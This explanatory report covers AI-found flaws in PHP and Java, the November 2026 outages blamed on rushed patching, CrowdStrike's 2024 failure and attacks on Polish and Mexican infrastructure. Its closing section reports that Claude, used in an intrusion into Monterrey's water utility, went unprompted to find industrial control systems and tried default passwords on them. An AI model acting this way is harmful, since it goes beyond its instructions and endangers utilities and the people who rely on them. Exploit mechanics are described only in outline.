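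### A flaw underneath every application

PHP runs on the web server. When someone requests a page, the PHP runtime (the program that executes PHP code) reads the request, fetches the data and assembles the page. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* cites survey data in which about 69.7% of websites with a known server-side language used PHP. Every site built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla uses it.

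IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* explains that both flaws are in the PHP runtime, so updating WordPress or rewriting a site's own code doesn't remove them. Every affected site needs the same fix, whether it belongs to a bakery or a government ministry.

The flaws arise when a request fails partway through, usually because PHP has run out of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP then abandons the request and goes straight to its clean-up code. If PHP was still building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats that piece as complete. An attacker can use this mistake to run code by carefully choosing the contents of the request. In the second flaw, leftovers from a failed request stay in memory until a later request uses them. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*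 notes that filters have no distinctive text to look for, because the attack works by making a request fail at a particular moment.

The oldest affected code dates from PHP 5.4, released in 2012. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, commissioned an outside audit in 2024 that produced 27 findings but covered only the most critical code, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. A developer fixing those findings noticed signs of the out-of-memory problem, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). Nobody had worked out how to attack it, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs. The developers prioritized clearer problems and then couldn't agree on a solution. The Foundation, which has one full-time employee, now calls this a "structural failure".

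### What AI contributed

On 30 July, OpenAI invited the security company Calif into Patch the Planet, a programme that gives researchers access to its models to search open-source software for flaws. Within two days, Calif's Ryan Austin had found several routes to an attack, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Calif, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, told PHP's developers about the first flaw on 11 August and sent a demonstration three days later. OpenAI independently reported the same cause on 11 August. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, identified it on 19 August using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

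Wiz says one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Calif gives people more of the credit. Austin says he used no special models, and in Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026) he recalls first wondering whether the tool had made a mistake. Security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

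PHP's developers had already noticed the underlying weakness, so AI helped most in turning it into a working attack. If Austin is right that anyone could have used his tools, an attacker with enough expertise might have done the same without access to a restricted model.

Three teams found the same root cause within three weeks. That would be very unlikely at RAND's older rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, but the teams were all examining PHP with similar models. PHP's developers kept the flaws secret for 71 days after the first report, which is within the usual 90-day limit but was long enough for someone else to learn of them.

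### From the first attempt to the patch

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online, and Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches at 14:00 UTC |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on a researcher's decoy servers |
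| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its KEV catalogue |

Amazon runs decoys, called honeypots, to attract attackers and study their methods. Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services, attributes the 17 October attempt on a decoy to a malicious actor because it came through a commercial anonymisation network while the flaws were still secret. Amazon noticed the attempt only on 21 October, when analysts reviewed old records, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. It doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, but they may have found them independently or heard about them from someone involved in the fix. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* notes that there is no evidence AI explains the attempt. Because the target was a decoy, the attempt also doesn't show that anyone broke into a real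 website.

Accounts of the leak conflict. IBTimes UK reports that a working attack tool came out on 20 October. The PHP Foundation says that at first only the CVE numbers and a wrong severity score circulated, without technical details. The foundation's account is probably more reliable, since its own people were handling the disclosure. PHP's developers responded by releasing on 21 October instead of the 22nd. Calif's video appeared that evening.

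The next morning, the software company Chainguard published packages containing the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers compare them with the old code. Almost four hours before Chainguard published them, Fastly, which filters traffic for websites, had seen a scanning tool named after the flaws. Many of the early exploits didn't work, but attackers had started before most owners could install the fix.

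### What the exposure counts measure

Censys, a company that scans the internet, published the most detailed count. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that about a week after the patch, 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions and 11.2 million were running fixed ones. About 26% of the services with a known version had the fix. More than 60 million others didn't reveal their version. The United States had 10.3 million of the known vulnerable services, and Germany had over 4 million.

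A service is a program that answers on one of a server's network ports, and one server can run several. News coverage often reported Censys's 32.5 million services as 32.5 million servers, but the number of servers must be lower. VirusTotal, a Google-owned security company, found about 5.1 million internet hosts using PHP, of which 3.8 million had at least one port open to attack, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). The two companies' counts may also differ because they can see different amounts of the internet.

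Neither number measures how many systems an attacker could break into. Censys relies on the version each service reports, and Linux distributors often add a security fix without changing the version number, so some of the 32.5 million were probably safe. Others were unpatched but had settings that would block a particular exploit. The count also misses vulnerable services that hide their version. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on outside scans got misleading answers "in both directions".

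The daily figures still show roughly how fast owners responded. They updated about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, together around three quarters of the fixes visible in the first week, and then the pace fell sharply. In early November, about 29 million of 46 million services (63%) were still vulnerable, down from 74% a week or so earlier, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). At a steady rate, half of the services would have been patched after roughly 20 days. This is faster than usual, but most of the progress came during two days of worldwide alarm.

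### Servers with no official fix

Many of the remaining servers run versions of PHP that its developers no longer support. The official releases on 21 October covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, the developers published only minimal changes to the source code, which someone has to build into a working package. They published nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

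Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations are past the end of support. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that 27% of PHP websites use version 7 and 7.7% use version 5, for a lower total of about 35%. Part of the gap comes from versions 8.0 and 8.1, which are also out of support but aren't included in that total. More of it may come from counting websites instead of installations, because an abandoned server counts as an installation even if it hosts no site that anyone visits.

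Owners of old servers can't always upgrade. A website written for PHP 7.0 may stop working on PHP 8.4, and its developer may no longer be available to update it. The operating system may also be too old. CentOS 7, a version of Linux once common on web servers, lost support in June 2024, so its normal update command can't fetch a fix. *PHP2Shell on Legacy Linux* (Dmytro, 2026) explains that an outside supplier offers repaired packages for it, but installing them means trusting that supplier's code on a live server. People who rent space on a shared server have to wait for the hosting company to install a fix.

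Some owners don't know their systems run PHP. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that PHP also runs the administration pages of many network appliances and embedded devices. He expects unsupported installations to be "targets for a long time". Attackers can keep improving their exploits while these systems stay the same.

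### Millions of attempts

Cloudflare, which protects websites by filtering their traffic, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and soon millions. But not every request that mentions the flaws is an attack. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third carried a label describing them as defensive checks. Many of the real attacks were probably the same faulty exploit tried against one address after another, so a large number of attempts doesn't necessarily mean that any succeeded.

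Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said PHP2Shell seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". Constantin (2026) also reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October. The attacker has to corrupt the server's memory without seeing it, and the layout of that memory depends on the build of PHP, its extensions and the application. An exploit for one server therefore rarely works on another, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

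Servers also have a standard defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which changes where a program's code and data sit in memory. An attacker has to get past it to run anything reliably. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most of the public exploits didn't work on real systems and that many looked AI-written.

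Network providers stopped some attacks before they reached PHP. Cloudflare had filters running about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers on its free plan. This protected unpatched sites, although attackers began altering their requests to get around the filters.

Other owners disconnected their systems. *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell días antes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the European Union's computer emergency team advised anyone who couldn't patch immediately to isolate their internet-facing applications. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Japanese banks suspended services. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down FRED, its widely used economic database. The shutdowns removed targets during the most dangerous hours,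 but they also interrupted services even where no break-in had occurred.

These barriers didn't stop every attack. On 24 October, attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi, who works for the AI search company Perplexity. He had deliberately made the attack easier by using a single PHP worker, so the result doesn't prove that it works everywhere. VulnCheck built an exploit that gets past ASLR on several PHP 8.4 releases. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, says his firm has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary servers under load and gives complete control of the machine, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

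AI may also make the tuning take much less work. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. If attackers could automate the work well enough to break into one in a thousand of the 32.5 million services, they would compromise 32,500.

### Confirmed break-ins and what remains unknown

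Two early reports of victims turned out to be unsupported. On 22 October, the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful attack on a customer after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The next day, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, linked a breach at a European government agency to PHP2Shell. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) relayed Unit 42's account of stolen password data and signs of AI agents. On 25 October, Unit 42 retracted the link because it couldn't confirm that the attackers had got in through either flaw, though the agency may still have suffered a breach.

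The best-documented campaign became public on 26 October, when the security company Dream reported that attackers had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and an internal management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers used PHP2Shell to get in and a separate Linux flaw to gain full control, then stole passwords, private keys and network settings. Unit 42 verified their tools and the results.

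The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attackers as having suspected links to China and their exploit as AI-assisted. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

Firewalls suit exploits that need tuning because many firewalls of the same model run the same software. An exploit that works on one has a good chance of working on others, whereas websites vary a great deal. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had selected 240 targets from about 19,000 devices. Attackers could reach these firewalls only because their administration pages were open to the internet, which owners can usually avoid.

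Around three weeks after the patch, Card said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that he had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation. He added that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins might still be discovered. O'Reilly says that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later, once investigators finish their work. An attacker who only reads a server's memory, which can contain passwords and access keys, may leave no trace, according to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The attacker could then log in with those passwords long after the owner installed the patch, and an investigator might never connect the login to PHP.

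## Java4Shell and the outages of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, four weeks after PHP's emergency patch, Calif disclosed a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. The disclosure came at the end of six days of outages at Microsoft, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Some officials and experts suspected that organisations were breaking their own systems by installing too many security fixes too quickly. If they were right, a model that finds flaws can cause losses without any attacker. A faulty security update did enormous damage in 2024, but the evidence that updates caused the November outages is much weaker.

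### A second flaw from Calif

The flaw, nicknamed Java4Shell, is in OpenJDK, the open-source code behind most versions of Java. Java programs often decode Base64, a way of writing binary data as text that is common in logins and file uploads. On recent Intel and AMD processors, Java speeds this up by handling 64 bytes at a time. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that if the text ends in a particular malformed way, a calculated length drops below zero and the decoder writes 64 bytes where it should write at most two. The other 62 overwrite neighbouring memory. An attacker can't choose those bytes but can control where they land, which is enough to read the server's memory and eventually run commands on it.

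Calif's Quang Luong found the flaw by using OpenAI's Codex agent to examine the more complex parts of OpenJDK. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that most of the agent's early findings were useless. It took about an hour to find the flaw and two more to produce the first working exploit, at a cost of less than $200. Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* dates the discovery to 24 October, but ITPro's *Java4Shell* reports that OpenAI did not release the model to approved security firms until 5 November, so Calif may have had early access.

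As with PHP, someone had noticed the problem before. A user reported the bug publicly in June, and in September a developer proposed a fix that was never merged. Calif found the bug independently and showed that attackers could use it to break in. Anyone who had read the June report closely could have tried the same thing up to five months before the patch.

Without logging in, Calif's researchers took over standard installations of six business products: Keycloak, PingFederate, Jira, Confluence, Jenkins and JFrog Artifactory. Keycloak and PingFederate control who can log in to a company's other systems, so an attacker who took over either one could get into many of those systems too. With a user account, the researchers could take over five more products, including Kafka and Elasticsearch.

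Before going public, Calif warned Google, Microsoft and government agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some details leaked, so Calif brought its disclosure forward. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released a fix the same afternoon. Other Java suppliers release fixed versions on their own schedules, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports. Hacktron's *Java4Shell* lists seven releases, including Java 18 and Java 26, that will never get a fix because their support has ended.

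*How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026) reported no confirmed attacks as of 18 November. One day is too short to conclude much, but the flaw is hard to exploit. An attack requires a recent version of Java and a particular type of processor, and each application needs its own exploit. Calif withheld the exploits it had built for specific products. Its chief executive thinks the difficulty of exploiting the flaw gives administrators some time, but he expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for five to ten years.

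### Five outages in six days

| Outage | Date in November | Main effect | Was a rushed security fix to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 | Email and other services failed in more than 70 countries | Unlikely |
| US air traffic control | 13 | Departures stopped nationwide for over four hours | Very unlikely |
| JPMorgan Chase | A few days later | Some banking services failed | Unknown |
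| Apple | 17 | iCloud and Apple Pay failed | Possible |
| NSA | 17 | A classified network went down | Possible |

According to the company's account in iDNES.cz's *Jak souvisel výpadek Microsoftu, špionážní agentury a leteckého provozu?*, Microsoft's outage came from a bug in a fix for the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. Microsoft began installing the fix in July and deployed it worldwide over several weeks without trouble. The bug could make servers stall, especially newer ones with more processor cores than the machines Microsoft had used for testing. In November, Microsoft moved its Teams traffic onto these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was unavailable for another reason. As servers stalled, their traffic overloaded the rest, and more than 80% eventually stopped responding. Microsoft's account doesn't describe the July change as a security fix, and the change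 ran for over three months before failing, so it is a poor example of rushed patching.

The outage still shows that a failed service can affect people's physical safety. At a hotel pool in Germany, an automatic system added too much chlorine, and its emailed warning never arrived. Hackaday reports that fifteen guests were affected and four went to hospital.

The air traffic failure began while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was replacing an old copper line with fibre at a site in Arkansas, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. When the new router came on, equipment in Texas also began flooding the network, and older machines became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The trouble reached 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the failure.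 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* adds that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and controllers landed them safely using the radios and radar that still worked.

Two days later, investigators had not settled on a root cause. The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as its installer configured it, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. Nobody has suggested that the job was an urgent security fix.

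The other three explanations are much shorter. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in an on-premises hardware system, which leaves open whether a recent update introduced it. Apple blamed an internal update without saying what it was for. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance, and officials said its most important functions kept working, according to Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*. JPMorgan and Apple said they found no sign of a cyberattack.

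### The claim that patches were to blame

The most specific claim comes from The Washington Sun, which cited three people familiar with the discussions. It reported that bank executives and NSA representatives had told members of Congress in closed sessions that attempts to fix AI-discovered flaws had caused the outages. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* relayed the account, in which an unnamed congressional source said organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

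If the account is accurate, it is useful evidence about the banks and the NSA, because they know what they changed on their own systems. It is compatible with JPMorgan's public explanation, since a security fix can contain a software bug. But the account is an anonymous, secondhand description of private remarks, and bankers have no special knowledge of why Microsoft's servers or the FAA's network failed.

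Better-established outlets support a weaker version of the claim. According to Hackaday, Reuters reported that experts and US officials thought rushed patches were behind the outages. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that most of the outages involved a system upgrade that went wrong. That finding doesn't establish Entrepreneur's further claim that AI is to blame, because the upgrades may not have been security fixes, and any that were may not have been for flaws that AI found.

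Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said publicly that there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected. Senator Josh Hawley replied to such assurances that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. The timing of the outages, soon after software fixes, is less remarkable than it looks. Microsoft issued about 1,400 fixes in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. When large organisations install fixes almost constantly, nearly every outage will happen soon after one.

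The dates also rule out the installation of Oracle's Java fix as a cause of the Microsoft and FAA failures, which happened days before its release. The fix came out on the same day as the NSA outage, and Calif had been warning Five Eyes agencies in the days before, so the NSA could already have been working on the flaw. Volz and Freedman write that it was unclear whether the outage was related to the Java flaw. Reuters' *AI discovered a critical flaw in a widely used programming language* (2026) notes that neither authorities nor companies had linked any of the outages to Java. It is reasonable to suspect rushed patching at the NSA, Apple and perhaps JPMorgan, but nobody has confirmed it.

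### The CrowdStrike update

There is no such doubt about the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for attacks, and it regularly sends customers new settings so the software can recognise new threats. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing* reports that the settings sent that day contained an extra input for which the software had no defined action. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres stopped working.

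The crash was so severe because CrowdStrike's software has access to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system that controls almost everything else. Security products need this access so they can start before malware can disable them. Recovery was slow because much of it had to happen one machine at a time. Menn reports in *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage* that on the first day, restarting a computer worked only if someone talked its user through a procedure specific to that machine. At half an hour each, fixing 8.5 million computers would take 4.25 million hours. PYMNTS also puts the manual labour in the millions of hours.

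Menn gives an estimated loss of $5.4 billion, or about $635 per computer, without saying who made the estimate or which companies it covers. The total is more than the $4 billion usually given for WannaCry and about half the figure for NotPetya, although the methods behind these estimates differ. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million, but it was threatening to sue, which gave it a reason to choose a high number.

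CrowdStrike attributed this outage to trying to respond quickly to new threats. It admitted that it had not tested the update on a wide range of devices or sent it to a small group of customers first. The outage involved neither an attacker nor AI-driven discovery, but the damage came from a shared dependency and privileged access that an attacker would also want to exploit.

### How much testing is worth the delay

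An owner who delays a fix risks a break-in, while one who installs it untested risks an outage. Suppose that each day of delay brings a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $5 million, and that an untested fix has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage. Each day of testing halves the chance of an outage. After *d* days of testing, the expected cost is:

expected cost = $5,000 × *d* + $20,000 × 0.5^*d*

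The last column of the table uses a break-in risk ten times as high.

| Days of testing | Cost at 0.1% risk a day | Cost at 1% risk a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
| 3 | $17,500 | $152,500 |

At the lower risk, testing for one or two days minimizes the expected loss. At the higher risk, it is better to install the fix immediately, despite the full 2% chance of an outage. Faster attackers can therefore cause more outages even if every owner decides sensibly and no attack takes place. The numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever testing takes time and the threat is growing.

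The number of fixes matters as well as the speed. If one fix in 1,000 is faulty and faults are independent, an organisation that installs 170 fixes has a 16% chance of getting at least one faulty one. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is 75%.

Software makers will also have less time to test. Project Zero, Google's security research team, used to give makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch before it published the details. It has dropped the extra 30 and will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, Hackaday reports. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Shorter deadlines give attackers with similar models less time to find the same flaws, but they leave makers as little as a third of the time to find mistakes in their patches.

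Urgent deadlines also make failures coincide. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a bad update, about ten will fail, probably at different times. If they all install the same update on the same day and it has a 1% chance of being faulty everywhere, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.

### Releasing updates in stages

The usual answer is a staged rollout, in which the supplier sends an update to a few machines and checks for problems before sending it to more. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines on the first day, another 9% on the second and the rest on the third. If it had noticed the fault within a day, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But on this schedule, machines wait an average of 1.9 days for protection. That would use up most of the three days CISA allows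 for fixing some flaws already under attack, and attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell within hours of the patch.

Each stage of a rollout only needs to last long enough for faults to appear. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers almost immediately, so even hour-long stages would have prevented most of the damage. Microsoft's July fix did go out in stages, but its bug appeared more than three months later, and only because heavy traffic coincided with missing servers. No practical delay would have caught the bug, though testing on the newer machines might have.

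Sometimes an owner can reduce the danger while the full fix is still in testing. Java has a start-up option that turns off the accelerated Base64 decoder, which contains the vulnerable code, and leaves the ordinary one working. Using this option is a much smaller change than installing a new version of Java. Hacktron warns that administrators still have to restart every running copy of Java and check that the option took effect, and that services that decode a lot of Base64 may slow down.

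## The 2025 attack on Polish energy sites and the exposure of industrial systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on computers, but restarting those computers can mean stopping a turbine or a pump, so owners often leave fixes until the next planned shutdown. On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and briefly stopped a turbine at a heating plant. Customers kept their heat and electricity. AI had almost no known part in the attack, but the case shows how much more than access attackers need to cause physical damage, and therefore where AI could help them.

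### The computers that run machinery

Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and control machinery (Help Net Security, *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers*, 2026). At unstaffed sites such as electrical substations, remote terminal units send measurements to a distant control room and carry out its commands. Operators follow the whole process on the screens of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from many controllers.

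Many controllers don't check who sent a command, so they carry out any properly formed command from anyone who can reach them. They also stay in use for decades. The Siemens S7-300 line, one of the types the attackers stopped in Poland, dates from the mid-1990s. According to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, many PLCs run outdated built-in software and have weak passwords, and a water utility may have one IT person looking after everything from email to the treatment plant.

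### How the attackers got in

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, traces the attack to the FortiGate devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway at every affected wind and solar farm. The devices were exposed to the internet and accepted logins with only a password. The attackers later reset them and destroyed most of the logs, so investigators couldn't establish how the attackers first got in. Some of the devices had previously had flaws that allowed remote code execution. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several.

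Once inside, the attackers mostly used passwords that the manufacturers or installers had set and nobody had changed. At most farms they logged in to Hitachi remote terminal units through an account named "Default" and installed corrupted software, which made the units restart endlessly. On another make of controller they deleted every file. They also reset the devices that connect older equipment to the network, then changed the passwords and addresses to slow down repairs. Some Hitachi units could have checked that new software was genuine, but their owners had never turned this feature on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it anyway. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* reports permanent damage to some equipment.

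| Target | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled control and communication devices | Grid operators lost remote contact, but generation continued |
| Heat and power plant with nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to wipe office computers and servers | Security software halted the wiping on more than 100 machines |
| Heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents | Stopped controllers and locked them with a password | A turbine and the water treatment stopped for a short time |

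The farms kept generating power because the damaged units handled communication and remote control, which the turbines and panels did not need to run. CERT Polska says the attackers' level of access also created a risk of disruption to generation. Even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The smaller heating plant had no direct connection to the farms' owners. CERT Polska spent more than three months reconstructing how the attackers reached it, which it describes in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers went from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, and from there into a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and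 used it to reach the plant's control systems. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but it found that such networks were commonly configured this way in Poland and believes the same is true abroad.

### Who did it, and whether AI helped

Investigators blame Russia but disagree about which part of the Russian state was responsible. The hijacked servers and routers largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to the FSB, Russia's security service. That group had no public record of destructive attacks. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos, an industrial security company that helped with the response, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, its name for Sandworm, the military intelligence hackers behind NotPetya. Breached.company reports that the security company ESET also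 suspects Sandworm.

The data-wiping program resembled some of Sandworm's earlier tools, but CERT Polska considered the resemblance too weak to determine whether Sandworm had taken part. Matching infrastructure is more specific evidence than a general resemblance between programs, so CERT Polska's case looks somewhat stronger, at least on the published evidence.

The only sign of AI comes from a manufacturing company that the same attackers hit that day. They ran a script there to destroy files, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the code that overwrites them. That code contains nonsensical comments, and it skips parts of each file, apparently to save time, in a way that makes it slower than overwriting the whole file. CERT Polska reports no sign of AI in the attacks on the energy sites. Some of the destruction there was automated, but that didn't require AI, since an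 ordinary script can work through a list of addresses.

### Blackouts in Ukraine and quiet access in the United States

Attackers have caused blackouts before. In December 2015, an attack in Ukraine cut power to about 230,000 people, or 250,000 according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes both to the group it suspects of the Polish attack.

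These outages were short because the attackers had mainly switched equipment off, and crews could switch it back on by hand. The 2015 blackout caused at most about 1.4 million person-hours of lost power (230,000 people for six hours), compared with at least 185 million from Hurricane Ida in Louisiana. A cyberattack would have to break equipment on a large scale to come close to Ida's total.

In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to the IT networks of some US infrastructure operators for at least five years, in sectors including energy, water, transport and communications. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. No attempt to do so has become public. The group may be waiting for a reason to act, or it may lack the means to turn access to an office network into physical damage. Because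 either could explain the lack of a known attack, it is weak evidence that the operators are safe.

### From access to physical damage

To do lasting harm through an industrial controller, an attacker has to learn which value matters, what the machine can tolerate and when a change would be dangerous. The controller's memory may contain the number 740 with nothing to show whether it is a temperature, a pressure or a count of bottles. By contrast, someone who has taken over an office computer can encrypt its files without knowing what the company does. In Poland, the attackers studied the smaller heating plant's network for a week and still failed to connect to some of its motor drives because they tried the wrong network port.

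That knowledge often doesn't transfer to the next site. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said at a briefing in Japan that until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to custom-build each physically destructive attack. For example, substations in Washington and Tokyo had different equipment and ways of communicating, he said, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*. His choice of date implies that systems have since become more alike.

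Safety equipment is another obstacle for attackers. Protection relays disconnect faulty electrical equipment, and separate safety controllers can shut down a process that leaves its normal range. Some protection, such as a spring-loaded pressure valve, takes no commands from a computer. But digital safety equipment is itself exposed. The attackers in Poland deleted essential files from protection relays in two cases.

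Staff can also take over, as they did at the smaller heating plant, where workers reset the controllers and reloaded program backups while the attackers were still in the network. They first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. Many operators would struggle with a longer disruption. In a survey of nearly 700 professionals by the training institute SANS, only 15% said they were fully able to run critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

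These obstacles matter for AI because every step of an attack has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a company, a 40% chance of getting from there to the control systems, a 10% chance of working out a harmful command and a 10% chance of getting past the safety equipment. The overall chance is 0.2%, and if AI made the first two steps certain, it would rise to only 1%. Raising just the third step from 10% to 50% would have the same effect. With both improvements, the overall chance would be 5%, or 25 times the original. Help with entry therefore improves an attacker's chances much more when the attacker also gets help with the physical process.

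### Help with entry and help with the process

The evidence from real attacks in 2026 is mostly about breaking into systems. In January an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and had Claude explore it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial systems and identified it as important, though nobody had asked it to look for such systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

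The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, so Claude supplied a missing skill by finding the control systems. But the attack ended before anyone needed to know how to disrupt a pumping station. Dragos concludes that current models don't give attackers new industrial capabilities but do make industrial systems easier to notice from inside an office network.

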